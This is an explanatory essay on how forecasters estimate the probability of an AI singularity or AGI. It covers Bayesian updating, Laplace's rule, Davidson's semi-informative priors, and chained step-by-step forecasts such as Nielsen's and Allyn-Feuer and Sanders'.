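# The probability of an AI singularity: how it is estimated and what a high estimate implies for other forecasts

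## What is an AI singularity, and what does a probability of one mean?

An AI singularity is a period of AI-driven progress so fast that it transforms the world within a few years. The usual argument for expecting one is that designing AI systems is intellectual work, so AI systems that can do it well can help build better systems, which then do it better still. Some forecasters think a singularity will probably happen soon, and others think it is unlikely. Nobody has observed one, so past frequencies can't settle the disagreement. Forecasters' probabilities express how strongly they believe a singularity will happen, given the evidence they have.

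### From Good to Vinge

The idea that machines might surpass the people who make them is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician Irving John Good explained how this could happen. He had sketched the explanation by 1959, and later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first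 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He offered this as an opinion, and it turned out wrong. The same paper contains a lot of probability theory, because Good was an early defender of Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. He listed estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred as one of the main difficulties of his subject. He was referring to how brains and machines recall information, but his forecast has the same problem.

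The word "singularity" has a separate origin in a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, which Ulam recalled in 1958. They discussed accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who also taught mathematics, used the word in a 1983 magazine article. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) set out the idea at length. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Such intelligence might come from computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge argued that once superhuman intelligence drove progress, progress would become so rapid that all existing models of the future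 would fail, and the human era would end.

### Three events that share the name

In mathematics, a curve has a singularity at a finite date if it rises to infinity as that date approaches. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose human-level AI systems take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. At double speed they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes such an infinity will actually happen. Some limit will stop the real process before that date, but until then the curve may accurately describe a long stretch of growth.

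A curve can fit a very long record and still be a poor guide to its own end point. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a well-known date that has just passed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. The projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. According to Cohen, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

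An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of progress speeds up the next. Chalmers takes this to be the core sense of "singularity". It requires progress to accelerate, but not to become infinite. AI systems may contribute to AI research for years without causing an intelligence explosion, if each round brings smaller gains than the last. Ord counts such cases as "recursive self-improvement" even where the gains quickly fizzle out.

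Vinge's singularity also includes the world outside the laboratory changing beyond recognition. An AI singularity, as defined at the start, is an event of this kind that is caused by AI and takes place over a few years.

An intelligence explosion could occur without transforming the world, and vice versa. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord argued that self-improvement might produce an extraordinarily intelligent system inside a data centre that still lacked the abilities needed to transform the economy at once. Much of the economic upheaval might also happen without any machine becoming smarter than a person, simply because workers made of software can be copied in moments and need no schooling. A reader made this point to the physicist Michael Nielsen in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, and Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable.

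Arguments for one event therefore do not necessarily support another, and some of them conflict. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools. One holds that technology follows smooth curves, so the timing of each advance can be predicted with fair precision. Vinge's followers hold that nobody can predict anything beyond the arrival of superhuman minds. Good's followers expect progress to leap ahead once such minds do the research. The mild forms of these views support each other, but the strong forms cannot all be true. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 has assumed that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up the trend.

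Other terms describe how capable AI is or how large its effects are, but not how fast the change happens. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though definitions differ in how much ability they require. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task; Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on the world are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. If those effects took fifty years to arrive, the AI would be transformative, but there would have been no singularity. Chalmers uses the word "singularity" but still allows decades for the step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and decades more for the step to superintelligence.

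### An event, a deadline and a test

A probability of a "singularity" is hard to use if the term is left undefined. Chalmers collected some early forecasts: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 (Good), greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 (Vinge), a singularity by 2021 (Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, who later withdrew the estimate) and human-level AI by 2030 (the inventor Ray Kurzweil). Averaging these dates would make little sense because they are forecasts of different events.

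A forecast also needs a deadline, because without one it can't be shown to be wrong, no matter how much time passes. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years. Vinge therefore named calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". He also wrote that if he was wrong, people would see computer hardware stop improving early in the 21st century, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

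A forecast also needs some way to decide whether the event has happened. Nielsen gave the singularity a deadline of 100 years but said it would leave the world "utterly unrecognizable". A reader objected that the continents would presumably still be there. Nielsen conceded that the phrase was too vague and proposed Vinge's "post-human era" instead, but that is not much easier to check.

This vagueness may do little harm while the event is far away. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) compares forecasters to hikers climbing towards a cloud. On the ground, the idea of a cloud is clear enough to help them plan, so they bring ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. When they first notice a faint haze, they can't tell whether they are in the cloud yet. They later agree that they are above it, but none of them can say exactly when they entered or left. The cloud represents AGI, and the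 clear air above it represents superintelligence. Ord thinks the haze has already begun: in February 2026 *Nature* published an article arguing that the best current systems should count as AGI, and Ord, who sets the bar higher, accepts that the question is open to debate.

For his own forecasts, Ord prefers a threshold of dramatic change to civilisation, such as when AI could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter replied that these milestones differ greatly from one another and that nobody can measure them. The commenter argued that people might disagree for years over whether AI "could" take over, and that it is unclear how to tell a permanently unemployable person from an unemployed one. The commenter concluded that if the aim is to ground the debate in something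 measurable, these milestones will fail just as AGI has.

Ord agreed that they were vague and could diverge, but he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how long people have to prepare. A forecaster who answers a more precise question, such as when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, must still work out how that date relates to the one that matters. The answer may also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

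Ord's defence works for planning, since a town can prepare for a flood without defining "flood" to the centimetre, but it does not work for scoring forecasts. If an event has no agreed test, a forecaster can always say afterwards that it has happened, or that it has not happened yet. The practical remedy is to forecast something measurable and to state separately the conditional probability of the larger change, which is how probable that change would be if the measurable thing occurred.

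### Degrees of belief and how to revise them

Here, a probability is a degree of belief. A person who gives an event a 70% chance is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from a bag of 70 red balls and 30 blue ones. Two people with different information can both reason well and still hold different probabilities. But each person's own probabilities must follow the rules of probability, a requirement called coherence. For example, someone who gives an event a 70% chance of happening must give it a 30% chance of not happening.

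The conditional probability P(Y given S) is the probability of Y, assuming S happens. It can be high even if S is very unlikely.

A commuter's morning shows how the rules work. She takes the 7:55 train, and the railway cancels the earlier 7:40 on 20 mornings out of 100. She finds the platform crowded 80% of the time when the 7:40 has been cancelled and 10% of the time when it has run. If the platform is crowded today, how likely is it that the railway cancelled the 7:40?

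Over 100 typical mornings, the 20 cancellations produce 16 crowded platforms, and the 80 normal mornings produce 8. That makes 24 crowded mornings in all. Adding up the ways in which something can happen, each weighted by its probability, is the *law of total probability*. Of the 24 crowded mornings 16 follow a cancellation, so the answer is 16/24, or two thirds. This is *Bayes' rule*, which for a hypothesis H and evidence E reads:

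P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Her probability before she saw the crowd, 20%, is the prior. The two thirds she arrives at is the posterior.

The calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. The prior odds of a cancellation are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A crowd is eight times as likely after a cancellation as otherwise (80% against 10%), so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of two thirds, as before. The result depends on the prior odds as well as the evidence. If the railway cancelled the 7:40 on only one morning in 100, the same crowd would raise the probability of a cancellation to only about 7%.

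No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason. If he had been 100 percent certain that God did not exist, not even God's appearance could have changed his mind.

The law of total probability also links a belief about one thing to beliefs about others. Suppose the commuter is late for work 75% of the time after a cancellation and 15% of the time otherwise. Before she reaches the platform, her probability of being late is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 27%. Once she thinks a cancellation is two thirds likely, it rises to 55%, assuming the crowd affects her journey in no other way. If she still tells her employer 27%, either her beliefs are incoherent or she has changed one of the two conditional probabilities.

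The same holds for larger questions. Let S be a singularity by a stated date and Y any other outcome, such as a sharp rise in economic growth:

P(Y) = P(Y given S) × P(S) + P(Y given not S) × P(not S)

If someone raises P(S) without changing either conditional probability, they must also change P(Y), unless the two conditional probabilities are equal.

By late 2026 these were practical questions. People were already using AI to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments to improve them. Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly spoke of giving AI more of the work of designing and building its successor. The companies both hope and fear that this will radically speed up AI progress.

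## What probability should one start from when it has never happened?

The commuter took her prior from a record of cancelled trains. There is no such record for an AI singularity, because one has never happened. The same is true of AGI, which could arrive without a singularity and is the milestone for which forecasters have worked out a prior in most detail. For either event, dividing past successes by past attempts gives a prior of zero, which no later evidence could raise.

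### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this problem by imagining someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and asking how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' rule then gives the next trial a probability of success of (s + 1)/(n + 2). This equals the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials. After three sunrises in three days, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

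For AGI, each year without it counts as a failure. Most accounts date the start of AI research to a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, which makes 64 failed years by the end of 2020. After n failures the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2), so it is 1/66 for 2021, 1/67 for 2022 and so on. The chance that all 16 years to the end of 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

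Tom Davidson worked through this calculation in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) and rejected it. Laplace's rule starts at 1/2, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The failures since then only partly correct the mistake, because a forecaster who had started from a more sensible figure would also have ended up below 20%.

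The early forecasts also depend on the length chosen for each trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, though nothing about AI differs between the two calculations. Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a building will stand for another month because it has stood for one month so far. Most buildings last far longer, and a sensible guess would take that into account.

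### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy keeps Laplace's way of updating and adds some general knowledge about how long hard research takes. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. His question is what someone should believe in 2021 after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing only two things each year: how much effort had gone into AI, and whether AGI existed yet. His definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same task. A forecaster has to choose four inputs:

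- The *first-trial probability*, f, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it.
- The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion. If v is small, a few failures change it a lot.
- The *start date* fixes how many past failures count.
- The *trial* is the unit of effort, which can be a year, an amount of research or an amount of computing power.

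Laplace's imaginary record held one success in two trials. The general version holds v successes in v/f trials, so that the success rate is f. After n real failures the record holds v successes in v/f + n trials, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

v / (v/f + n) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Setting f = 1/2 and v = 1 gives back Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

When each trial is one year, Davidson chooses f = 1/300 and v = 1. These values give a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year of research. After 64 failures, the chance is 1/364 for 2021, and it declines to 1/379 for 2036. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 pass without AGI is 363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379, or 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

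The 64 years without AGI change this estimate little. With v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years, so 64 years of failure are not very surprising. Under Laplace's rule, the same 64 years cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66.

Davidson chooses v by asking what size of update seems reasonable. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With v = 0.1, the chance falls to 1/600, which he finds far too large a drop for such an unsurprising run. With v = 10, even 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, which he finds too small a drop. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range makes little difference. At f = 1/300, for example, moving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%.

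The start date also matters little, provided f is low. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. A sceptic might start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally from that date lowers the estimate to 0.2%. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. This reduces the seven thousand years before 1956 to between about 140 and 220 trials and brings the estimate back up to around 3%.

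### Choosing a reference class

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the answer, and it can't be derived from a formula. It has to be estimated from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble AGI in some relevant way, and Davidson uses four of these classes.

| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
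| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He lists 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the work, one example is the path from the first powered flight to the Moon landing. The list leaves out projects that failed, and he allows for this in his cautious estimate, which gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort.

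The record of transformative technologies is much shorter. He counts two in about ten thousand years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Because technology now advances much faster than it used to, he assumes the chance of another such change in a given year rises with that year's progress. AGI is only one way such a change could happen, so its chance must be lower.

The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. A forecaster who gave a generous probability to every ambitious goal of every research field would have to expect far more breakthroughs than actually happen. The figure for mathematics comes from data that the research group AI Impacts collected on how long conjectures stay open.

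The mathematical conjectures have the best data but are the least like AGI. The ambitious technologies resemble it most, but Davidson picked them by hand. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and says someone else could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower probability.

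Another objection is that the method would give a sizeable probability to almost anything, including the coming of the Messiah. Davidson answers that the inputs would differ, because most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, human brains show that general intelligence can exist, and a well-funded field is working on it with growing resources. His preferred reference class therefore assumes that AGI is possible and that the people pursuing it are serious, so anyone who rejects that assumption will also reject the 4%.

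### From 4% to 8%

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so a calendar year is a crude unit of effort. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all the AI research done so far. He uses percentages because he is very unsure how much effort AGI will take, even to within a factor of ten.

He sets the scale so that a typical research field gets one trial a year. Research in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had recently grown by about 11% a year, so AI gets roughly two and a half trials a year. That makes about 160 failures by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036. With f = 1/300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 459/499, or 8%. The figure only doubles because the faster growth raises the number of past failures as well as the number of future trials.

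A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. This definition requires a way to convert research into computing. OpenAI found that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treats 1% more research as equivalent to about 5% more computing.

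He then assumes that the price of computing falls a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. In 2020 the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if spending on the largest run rises to $100 million by then, and 13% if it rises to $100 billion.

He also tried deriving f from biology. One version assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computation on one system as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10^24 operations. Another uses the computation in all animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41 operations. The evolutionary version treats AGI as much harder but gives a higher probability by 2036, 17% against 12%, because it assumes that AGI was impossible until developers used enough computation to run a brain for two weeks. That had happened only recently, so there are hardly any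 failures to count. Averaging several such approaches gives 15%.

Davidson combines the three kinds of trial by giving each a starting weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates these weights on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020, which shifts weight away from any version that gave it a high chance of arriving by then and toward the others.

This update can be large. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses f = 1/10, with each calendar year as a trial. The 64 failures by 2020 are certain if AGI is impossible, but have a probability of only 9/73 if f = 1/10 is right. The likelihood ratio of about 8 turns odds of 1 to 4 that AGI is impossible into odds of about 2 to 1. The forecaster then gives AGI by 2036 a 5.9% chance, lower than the 6.3% given by someone who began with the same 20% but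 a less optimistic f = 1/100.

Davidson's central inputs give a combined 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036, which he rounds to 8%, and a 20% chance by 2100. His low estimate for 2036, 1.3%, uses f = 1/1000, leaves out computing and starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate, 18%, uses f = 1/100, mostly late start dates, and fast growth in research and spending. The low estimate combines several cautious choices and the high one several bold ones, and he considers both quite extreme.

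The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for different inputs, with no probability yet assigned to AGI being impossible. The forecast growth in research and computing also increases from left to right.

| Trial | f = 1/1000 | f = 1/300 | f = 1/100 | f = 1/100, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

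When trials are counted in calendar years, raising f from the bottom to the top of Davidson's preferred range multiplies the estimated probability by six. Counting trials in computing power instead of years nearly quadruples the estimate at his central value of f. A late start date matters mainly when f is high, because past failures have little effect on the estimate otherwise.

These results weaken the common argument that decades of failure make AGI very unlikely to arrive soon. Even someone who began as optimistically as Laplace and counted weighted failures from 5000 BC would still give AGI a 5% to 7% chance of arriving by 2036. Within this method, a figure near 1% requires having believed, before any research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

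### Objections to the method

The research organisation Epoch AI explained the framework in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) and pointed out how much the estimate depends on subjective choices. The reference classes and the upward adjustments for research and computing largely determine the result, and different choices would change it a great deal. Davidson agrees, but thinks that using a few imperfect classes is better than using none, and he published a tool that lets readers enter their own inputs.

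Epoch AI notes, as Davidson had, that small changes in the definition of AGI would probably not change the answer, because the reference classes are so broad. This is a serious limitation for a singularity prior, since a somewhat more demanding event could easily receive the same number. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that AGI within this century is at least plausible. Its walk-through mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is the result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a result of about 15%.

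A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of the walk-through, raised a more basic objection. The commenter argued that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. They also argued that a constant chance per trial makes the whole model useless, because the earliest attempts at an invention have practically no chance of success. The chance stays low until the necessary knowledge and materials exist, and then success becomes almost inevitable. For example, thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb.

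Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for his bulb's filament, any of which might have worked. The critic answered that inventors had patented incandescent bulbs about 40 years before Edison, so his search covered only the last stage of the bulb's development, when the chance of success may have been roughly constant.

The critic describes how inventions happen more accurately, and Davidson concedes that a constant yearly chance of success is unrealistic. But he argues that a more realistic assumption barely changes the estimate. He tested versions in which AGI requires several independent parts, so the yearly chance starts near zero and climbs for decades. If the chance of success in the first 100 years stays the same, requiring two parts raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 parts raises it to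 6.9%.

This defence works only for someone who has no idea how many parts are missing. If three independent parts were missing in 2020, and each had the 20% chance of being completed by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of completing all three by then would be 0.8%. The objection is strong for anyone who can tell how far away AGI is, but Davidson set out to make an estimate without that knowledge.

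One academic who reviewed the work questioned whether a single probability was the right goal. Heads gets a probability of 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about, even though we know much more about the first. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted priors and to choose actions with a rule that accounts for the lack of confidence.

Davidson accepted that merging the priors suits only people who want to maximise their average payoff, and he gave an example in which a different rule changes the decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety yields 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing yields 1 either way. AGI is near under one of five equally weighted priors and far off under the other four. Investing then yields 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average does not invest. Someone who wants to minimise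 their worst regret, meaning the loss compared with the best available choice, does invest, because their regret could be at most 1 if they invest but 2 if they don't.

The example shows that some decisions require more information than a central estimate of 8%, but 8% could still be the right figure for someone who needs a single prior to update. The reviewer also doubted that any list of inputs could be complete, since a hostile government or a war over AI might change the odds. Davidson agreed that his result is one perspective among several.

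### The evidence it leaves out

The method ignores progress in AI by design. Someone isolated since 1956 would not know what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, or what AI researchers expect. Davidson's figures are a starting point from 2021, not a current forecast. He recommends taking such a figure and then asking whether the remaining evidence supports a higher or lower one (see "How far should new evidence move the estimate?").

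Updating these estimates only for the passage of time ignores any improvement in AI since 2020. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version, 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026 would give a chance of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years that remain. The calculation also assumes that everyone can tell whether AGI exists yet, and by 2026 people disagreed about that.

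### Who bears the burden of proof?

Many people respond to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs exceptionally good arguments. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this was his own first reaction. He suggests that the reaction usually rests on an unstated prior. A founder who says her company will be the next Google, for example, has to explain how it differs from all the other start-ups whose founders thought the same. He therefore asks which prior applies to AI and how much evidence it would take to overcome it.

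His forecast is for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gives it a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also gives a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important in history.

The prior least favourable to Karnofsky treats all centuries alike. If humanity lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, a given century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is visibly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and AI came to compete with people at recognising speech and images less than a century after the first programmable computers.

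He treats two other sources of doubt similarly. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden leap look unlikely. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, but he still finds the recent steadiness a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. Some people also dismiss new forecasts because AI has disappointed so often before, but there have been fewer failed predictions of human-level AI than people tend to assume. According to a review he cites, excitement about it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term prospect.

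For the chance of AI itself, Karnofsky relies on Davidson's work, whose estimates are "not much lower" than his own, and he concludes that no enormous burden of proof remains. Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and Karnofsky's two thirds to odds of 2 to 1. Moving from the first to the second requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, as strong as the crowded platform was for the commuter. Moving from 8% to 10% by 2036 requires a ratio of only about 1.3. The events differ slightly, but AGI would include the systems Karnofsky has in mind, so the prior for those systems should be at least as high as the prior for AGI.

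Only people who accept Davidson's inputs need so little evidence. A sceptic who uses calendar years and f = 1/3000, the lowest value Davidson thinks is easily defensible, gives AGI about a 2.5% chance of arriving by 2100. To raise that to two thirds, the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 80.

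## Does breaking the event into steps give a better number?

Davidson's method treats AGI as a single event and ignores the steps that lead to it. Other forecasters list those steps, estimate a probability for each, and multiply. This method can use the knowledge of someone who can't estimate the chance of a singularity but may know a lot about computer chips or the cost of robots. The multiplication is sound, but people often use the wrong probabilities, and the most common mistakes make the answer too low.

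### Nielsen's three steps

Around 2010 Michael Nielsen divided Vinge's scenario into three events in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until it far exceeds that of people.
- C: this transforms the world so much that the human era ends. C is the singularity.

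On these definitions C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A, so

P(C) = P(C given B) × P(B given A) × P(A)

If 50 of 100 possible futures contain human-level AI, and in half of those the AI then improves itself rapidly, 25 futures remain. If the world is transformed in 60% of those 25, then 15 futures contain a singularity, so its probability, P(C), is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%.

Nielsen asked which values a reasonable person could hold, given how little anyone understood about brains or machine intelligence. Someone who put P(A) at 0.01 would need a deep insight into human thought that he believed nobody yet had. To put it at 0.99, they would have to be sure that no unknown obstacle lay ahead and rule out a major collapse of civilisation within the century, to which he gave a probability of at least a few percent. He also warned that people are usually overconfident. In a 1960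 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| P(C), by multiplication | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen considered both ends of the widest range extreme, because reaching either one means choosing the most extreme value at every step. He thought a moderate person would estimate roughly 1% to 50%. Even the lowest figure, 1 in 500, seemed to him too high to dismiss for an event of this size.

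### Splitting a step

The first reader to comment complained that Nielsen had given every step a middling probability and so had fixed the answer in advance. Another reader inserted a step between B and C, in which the superintelligent machines care about the physical world instead of retreating into virtual worlds of their own. If the new step and the one after it each get Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for P(C given B) falls to 0.04 to 0.81, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

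Nielsen replied that the extra step, B′, doesn't change the identity. If C requires B′, then P(C given B) equals P(C given B′) × P(B′ given B), so the product must stay the same. Suppose P(C given B) is 0.5. If the two steps are equally likely, each must have a probability of about 0.71, and if one is 0.6, the other must be about 0.83. Someone who gives each step 0.5 has cut the estimate to 0.25 without any reason.

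| Parts that a step of 0.5 is split into | What each part must be, if all are equal | Result if each part gets 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.001 |

The reader then proposed a chain of eight or so steps. One was that somebody would combine the right software with the right hardware, which is not guaranteed, just as the ancient Greeks had a simple steam engine but no good use for it. Another was that the owners would let the machine run for long enough to develop. Nielsen multiplied part of this chain together and got less than a 1% chance that a working AI design would ever be used, which he thought nobody reasonable could believe. In a simpler case, four extra conditions at 0.5 each would imply a probability of more than 93% that people who had built human-level machines would keep them locked away. Nielsen could think of hardly any important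 technology that had stayed locked away for long. He concluded that a sceptic who reached such a figure should raise the probabilities of the individual steps.

The reader answered that the same objection applied to Nielsen's own three steps, and this is partly right. Had Nielsen treated A and B as one step, "people build human-level AI that goes on to improve itself", and given it 0.1 to 0.9, his widest range would have been 2% to 81%. His figure of 1 in 500 therefore depends partly on how he divided the event into steps. The identity can reveal that a set of probabilities is inconsistent, but it can't be used to choose them. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 can't be reasonable for every possible step, since some steps include much more than others.

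One of the last commenters pointed out that when people estimate the probability of an event and then of each step towards it, the steps often don't multiply to the first estimate. People avoid extreme probabilities, so they may give 0.9 to a step that deserves 0.99. Ten steps at 0.99 multiply to about 90%, but ten at 0.9 multiply to about 35%. A long chain would help if people's errors were random, because they would tend to cancel, but this bias compounds with each step. The commenter therefore preferred to ask directly for the probability of the whole event.

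### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known long chain for advanced AI comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who trained in semiconductor physics and worked at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest and followed the contest in defining the event, which they call *transformative AGI*, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They set the human cost at $25 an hour. This definition is much more demanding than human-level intelligence, and a singularity might happen without meeting it, for example if AI transformed science and industry while robots remained expensive.

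| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
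| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and they ask whether their framework is fair. They say it could go wrong by ignoring parallel routes to the same result or by using ordinary probabilities where conditional ones belong, but they believe they avoided both errors. For example, they assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI will build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does, and will face higher risks of war and regulation.

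Breaking a forecast into ten steps does not have to produce a tiny probability. If each step had a probability of about 91%, the product would be 41%, which is the probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign to transformative AGI by 2100. That is about twice the 20% that Davidson's prior gives for the same date, under a similar definition. For arrival by 2043, however, their probability is far lower than his.

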